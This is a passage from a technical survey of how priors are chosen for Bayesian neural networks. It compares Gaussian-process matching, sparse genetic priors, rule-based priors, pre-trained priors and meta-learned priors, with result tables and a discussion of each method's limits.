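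Earlier work minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead. This requires estimating the entropy of the network's function prior, which is hard to do from samples. In Tran and colleagues' comparison, minimising this divergence improved the match for a few steps and then made it worse.

### Gains and costs of matching

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for three convolutional networks without data augmentation. All the Bayesian results come from stochastic-gradient sampling.

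| Method | LeNet-5 | VGG16 | PreResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian prior | 74.7% | 81.5% | 85.3% |
| Standard Gaussian prior, cold posterior | 74.1% | 82.3% | 87.7% |
| Matched Gaussian prior | 75.2% | 83.3% | 86.9% |
| Hierarchical prior | 75.2% | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Matched hierarchical prior | 76.5% | 87.0% | 88.2% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 71.1% | 82.0% | 87.8% |

The matched hierarchical prior did best on all three networks, but matching accounts for only about one percentage point of its advantage. On VGG16, replacing fixed variances with adjustable ones had already added 4.6 points without a Gaussian process.

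In regression, matching helped on large data sets as well as small ones. On 506 Boston house prices, it reduced the error of a network with two hidden layers from 3.09 to 2.84. On 45,730 protein measurements, it reduced the error from 4.38 to 3.66. The protein network has about 42,000 weights, roughly as many as there are training examples, so we would expect the prior to still matter. With eight hidden layers, however, the matched Gaussian did slightly worse than the standard one on the protein data. When Tran and colleagues trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, the standard Gaussian did badly with few images, and the matched Gaussian beat it at every size.

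The computation needed for matching does not depend directly on the size of the data set, but it grows with the cube of the number of comparison inputs. For a network with one hidden layer and four variances to choose, Tran and colleagues also tried cross-validation on all 9⁴ = 6,561 combinations, with nine possible values for each variance. This found marginally better settings but took more than a day on 512 processor cores, while matching ran in a reasonable time on a four-core laptop.

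Tran and colleagues concede that their choice of a Gaussian process as the target is "essentially heuristic". *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* objects that such a target reduces Bayesian deep learning to approximate Gaussian process inference. If a network matched a single zero-mean Gaussian process exactly, it would also learn compositional functions as slowly as Giordano and colleagues proved such processes do. Their bound does not directly cover Tran and colleagues' networks, which only approximately match a mixture of Gaussian processes.

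### Recognising unknown classes

A classifier has to divide its probability among the classes it knows, so ideally it would spread that probability evenly when an image shows something else. Tran and colleagues trained LeNet-5 on MNIST digits and tested it on images of other characters. Matched priors gave more uncertain predictions for these images than fixed priors did.

Silvestro and Andermann (2020), in *Prior choice affects ability of Bayesian neural networks to identify unknowns*, compared several weight priors using Markov chain Monte Carlo, the family of sampling methods that includes HMC. The prior substantially affected how often the network confidently assigned data to the correct class and how often it recognised unfamiliar data as unknown. The best prior was different for each data set. They recommend testing several priors, but a validation set normally contains no unknown classes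 to test them on. One could leave a known class out of training as a substitute, though the unknown classes that turn up later may be quite different from it.

### Sparse inputs and weak signals

In genetics, researchers often know roughly how many inputs matter and how much of the outcome the inputs can explain, even if they don't know which ones matter. Cui, Havulinna and colleagues (2020) build priors from both facts in *Informative Bayesian Neural Network Priors for Weak Signals*.

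An ordinary spike-and-slab prior includes each input independently with probability p. With 400 inputs and p = 0.05, this implies about 20 relevant inputs, give or take 4. Cui and colleagues instead put a prior directly on the number m of relevant inputs and make all sets of m inputs equally likely. In one test, their prior was flat from 0 to 30 and fell off steeply above that. If a model already uses 30 inputs, the prior odds in favour of adding a particular extra input are about 1 to 145, compared with 1 to 19 under the independent prior. Including correct inputs can therefore help to exclude false ones. In a linear regression with 20 real signals among 400 inputs, the new prior did no better than the ordinary one when noise was low, but clearly better when noise was high.

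The second fact is the proportion of variance explained,

PVE = Var f / (Var f + σ²)

where Var f is the variance of the network's output across the inputs and σ² is the noise variance. Take f(x; w) = wx with σ = 1 and inputs of variance 1. Under a standard Gaussian prior, the median PVE is 31%, and there is only an 8% chance that it is below 1%. A geneticist who expects a gene to explain about 1% of a trait should use a prior standard deviation of about 0.15, which brings the median down to 1%. For a deep network there is no such simple formula, so Cui and colleagues draw networks from the prior, calculate the PVE of each, and adjust the prior's scale until the distribution of PVE matches the user's belief.

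They tested this on seven public data sets, to which they added 100 irrelevant inputs and enough noise that no model could explain more than about 20% of the variance. The table shows the percentage of variance explained on test data. The two Gaussian priors differ in whether their scales are set by cross-validation or by a further prior.

| Data set | Observations | Gaussian, cross-validated | Gaussian, hierarchical | Hierarchical, with both facts |
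|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 300 | 0.2% | 11.2% | 18.6% |
| Boston | 500 | −0.2% | 5.2% | 10.1% |
| Energy | 700 | 0.3% | 14.8% | 15.7% |
| Concrete | 1,000 | 0.0% | 8.1% | 11.6% |
| Kin8nm | 8,100 | 1.0% | 13.2% | 15.3% |
| Bike | 17,000 | −2.9% | 14.9% | 16.6% |
| California | 20,000 | 6.4% | 13.8% | 14.1% |

The gain from the two facts tends to be smaller on larger data sets, falling from 7.4 points on Yacht to 0.3 on California. On the original data, without the added inputs and noise, the gain was at most 1.6 points. The horseshoe, a general-purpose prior that shrinks most weights strongly but lets a few stay large, reached 16.3% on Yacht and 10.5% on Boston, so some of the benefit doesn't require specific knowledge.

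Cui and colleagues had added the irrelevant inputs and the noise themselves, so their knowledge was bound to be correct. In a more realistic test, they predicted blood metabolites for 4,620 people from variants in six genes, taking the expected signal strength from an earlier study. Using this expectation improved accuracy for every gene. For one gene, predictions were better than the average outcome only with the prior that used both facts.

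### Rules about the task

Other knowledge takes the form of a rule, such as that a pendulum with friction cannot gain energy. Sam, Pukdee and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Neural Networks with Domain Knowledge Priors*, write a rule as a function φ(w, x) that is zero when the network obeys it at input x and positive otherwise. For the pendulum, φ is the predicted increase in energy, or zero if the network predicts a decrease. They then define a prior by

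log p(w) = −(1/2τ²) Σⱼ φ(w, x′ⱼ)² − (1/2s²)‖w‖² + constant

The sum runs over unlabelled inputs x′ⱼ, and a smaller τ enforces the rule more strictly. The other term is an ordinary Gaussian prior with standard deviation s. Because the full distribution is awkward to use directly, a correlated Gaussian approximates it and serves as the prior when the network learns from labelled data.

The researchers tested four rules on two-layer networks, and the table below covers three of them. In DecoyMNIST, a background patch in each digit image indicates one class in training and another in testing. The rule is that background pixels should not affect the output. In MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records, the rule lists combinations of measurements that call for treating low blood pressure.

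| Task | Performance, isotropic prior | Performance, rule-based prior | Rule violation, isotropic prior | Rule violation, rule-based prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecoyMNIST (accuracy) | 76.4% | 78.2% | 1.06 | 0.44 |
| MIMIC-IV (ranking score, higher is better) | 0.6981 | 0.6983 | 0.1624 | 0.1619 |
| Pendulum (error, lower is better) | 0.0036 | 0.0041 | 0.0319 | 0.0025 |

On the pendulum task, the network's predictions followed the rule much more closely but were no more accurate. Sam and colleagues explain that the task's 18,000 labelled examples were already enough. On the hospital records, the network could already learn most of the rule from the labels.

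DecoyMNIST is the most relevant case for correcting bias because its training data are misleading. The rule helped only partly. Networks drawn from the rule-based prior had a violation of 0.02, which rose to 0.44 after training on the misleading images. Some of this increase may occur because trained networks respond more strongly to all pixels. A prior matched to a Gaussian process by Tran and colleagues' method scored 75.5%, slightly below the isotropic prior. Knowing that a function is smooth does not help to decide which pixels to ignore. Blanking out the background would be more direct, but it would require locating the background in every new image, whereas the prior needs this information only for the images used to build it.

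A rule can also be wrong, for instance if the pendulum has a hidden motor. In the earlier example of estimating one mean from many measurements, a Gaussian prior improves the estimate only if its centre is within about 1.4τ of the truth, so a stricter prior must be closer to the truth to help. Enough labelled data will overcome a wrong rule if they cover the same inputs as the rule. Nothing corrects the rule at inputs without labelled data, which is also where a correct rule would help most.

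The remaining rule expresses a preference instead of a fact. On employment data from Alabama, Sam and colleagues penalised differences between the network's predictions for Black and White people. The sampled networks' predictions differed less between the two groups, with no loss of accuracy.

### Pre-trained priors

A prior can also carry knowledge from other data. Engineers commonly start training from weights already learned on a large data set, but this starting point does not change the loss. In *Pre-Train Your Loss*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) turn the earlier training into a prior. They continue training on the first task, record the weights along the way, and fit a Gaussian to them. Its mean is a good solution to the first task, and its covariance describes the directions in which the weights can vary while still solving that task well. They multiply the covariance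 by a factor λ, because certainty about the first task does not imply certainty about the new one. They give newly added layers an ordinary zero-mean Gaussian prior.

The table shows the error on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network. The researchers built the prior from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, without using its labels.

| Training images | Bayesian, pre-trained prior | Bayesian, zero-mean prior | Ordinary training from pre-trained weights |
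|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73.8% | 86.1% | 83.6% |
| 100 | 43.1% | 68.0% | 61.0% |
| 1,000 | 21.6% | 44.9% | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 7.8% | 11.6% | 10.9% |
| 50,000 | 4.0% | 4.4% | 4.4% |

The pre-trained prior helped most with 100 to 1,000 training images, and its advantage had almost disappeared at 50,000. It lasted longer on CIFAR-100, which has fewer images per class. The error there with 50,000 images was 16.4%, compared with 18.8% for the zero-mean prior. The advantage was also larger on a newer set of CIFAR-10 test images, where the error was 8.8% with the pre-trained prior and 11.3% with the zero-mean prior. Most of the benefit does not require Bayesian averaging, since a single network trained with the pre-trained prior had an error of 26.8% at 1,000 images.

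Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues argue that every informative prior comes from data, and that learning one is legitimate as long as it does not use the same labelled data as the likelihood. Their own procedure doesn't quite meet this condition, because they chose λ by its performance on held-out images from the new task, then retrained on all the images, including the held-out ones. They chose the temperature the same way, from values between 1 and 10⁻⁸, so some of the Bayesian results may come from cold posteriors.

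Tran and colleagues consider such tuning legitimate but incompatible with classical Bayesian principles. A strict Bayesian could put a prior on λ instead. If that prior gave ten values equal probability, the total log loss on the data would exceed that of the best single value by at most log 10 ≈ 2.3, so tuning would gain little. But if the model is misspecified, held-out data can be a better guide than Bayes' rule, as in Grünwald and van Ommen's regression with squared error.

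A more serious problem is that a learned prior can carry over the biases of its source. Suppose again that the true slope is 3 and that the instrument for the new task reads 10% too high. If the earlier data came from an accurate instrument, the prior is centred near 3 and reduces the error until the new data outweigh it. If they came from the same faulty instrument, the prior and the new data both favour 3.3, and the posterior is even narrower around the wrong value. Increasing λ weakens the prior but does not move its centre. Similarly, a prior learned from images in which waterbirds nearly always appear over water would be poorly suited to correcting that bias. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues did not test a source with a known bias.

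### Learning a prior from many data sets

Many related data sets can show how the function varies between tasks, whereas a single earlier task gives one good set of weights. *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* learns a Gaussian prior over weights from such a collection of data sets. An additional network converts each data set into an approximate posterior. Training adjusts the prior and this network so that the model predicts the rest of a data set well from part of it, and so that the approximate posterior is accurate.

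The learned priors produced sawtooth waves, step functions and synthetic heart signals that were almost indistinguishable from the real ones. Each prior was still Gaussian, but its means and correlations were learned, whereas the usual prior has zero means, equal variances and no correlations. This suggests that the Gaussian form is less limiting than the usual choice of parameters.

The experiments then compared learned and standard priors under six inference methods. One task was to predict rainfall around Switzerland from data that left out Switzerland itself, so predictions there depended heavily on the prior. The learned prior almost always improved the results, but they still differed considerably between inference methods, so a good prior did not make up for poor inference.

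A prior learned from few data sets can overfit to them. In one test, the model had to predict the age of infant abalone, a kind of shellfish, using a prior learned from only two data sets, one of males and one of females. Learning the entire prior led to overfitting, and the best results came from learning 80% of it and leaving the rest at standard values. In a test with ten data sets on gene activity in cells, learning 50% worked best. The method cannot learn a prior for users who have only one data set.
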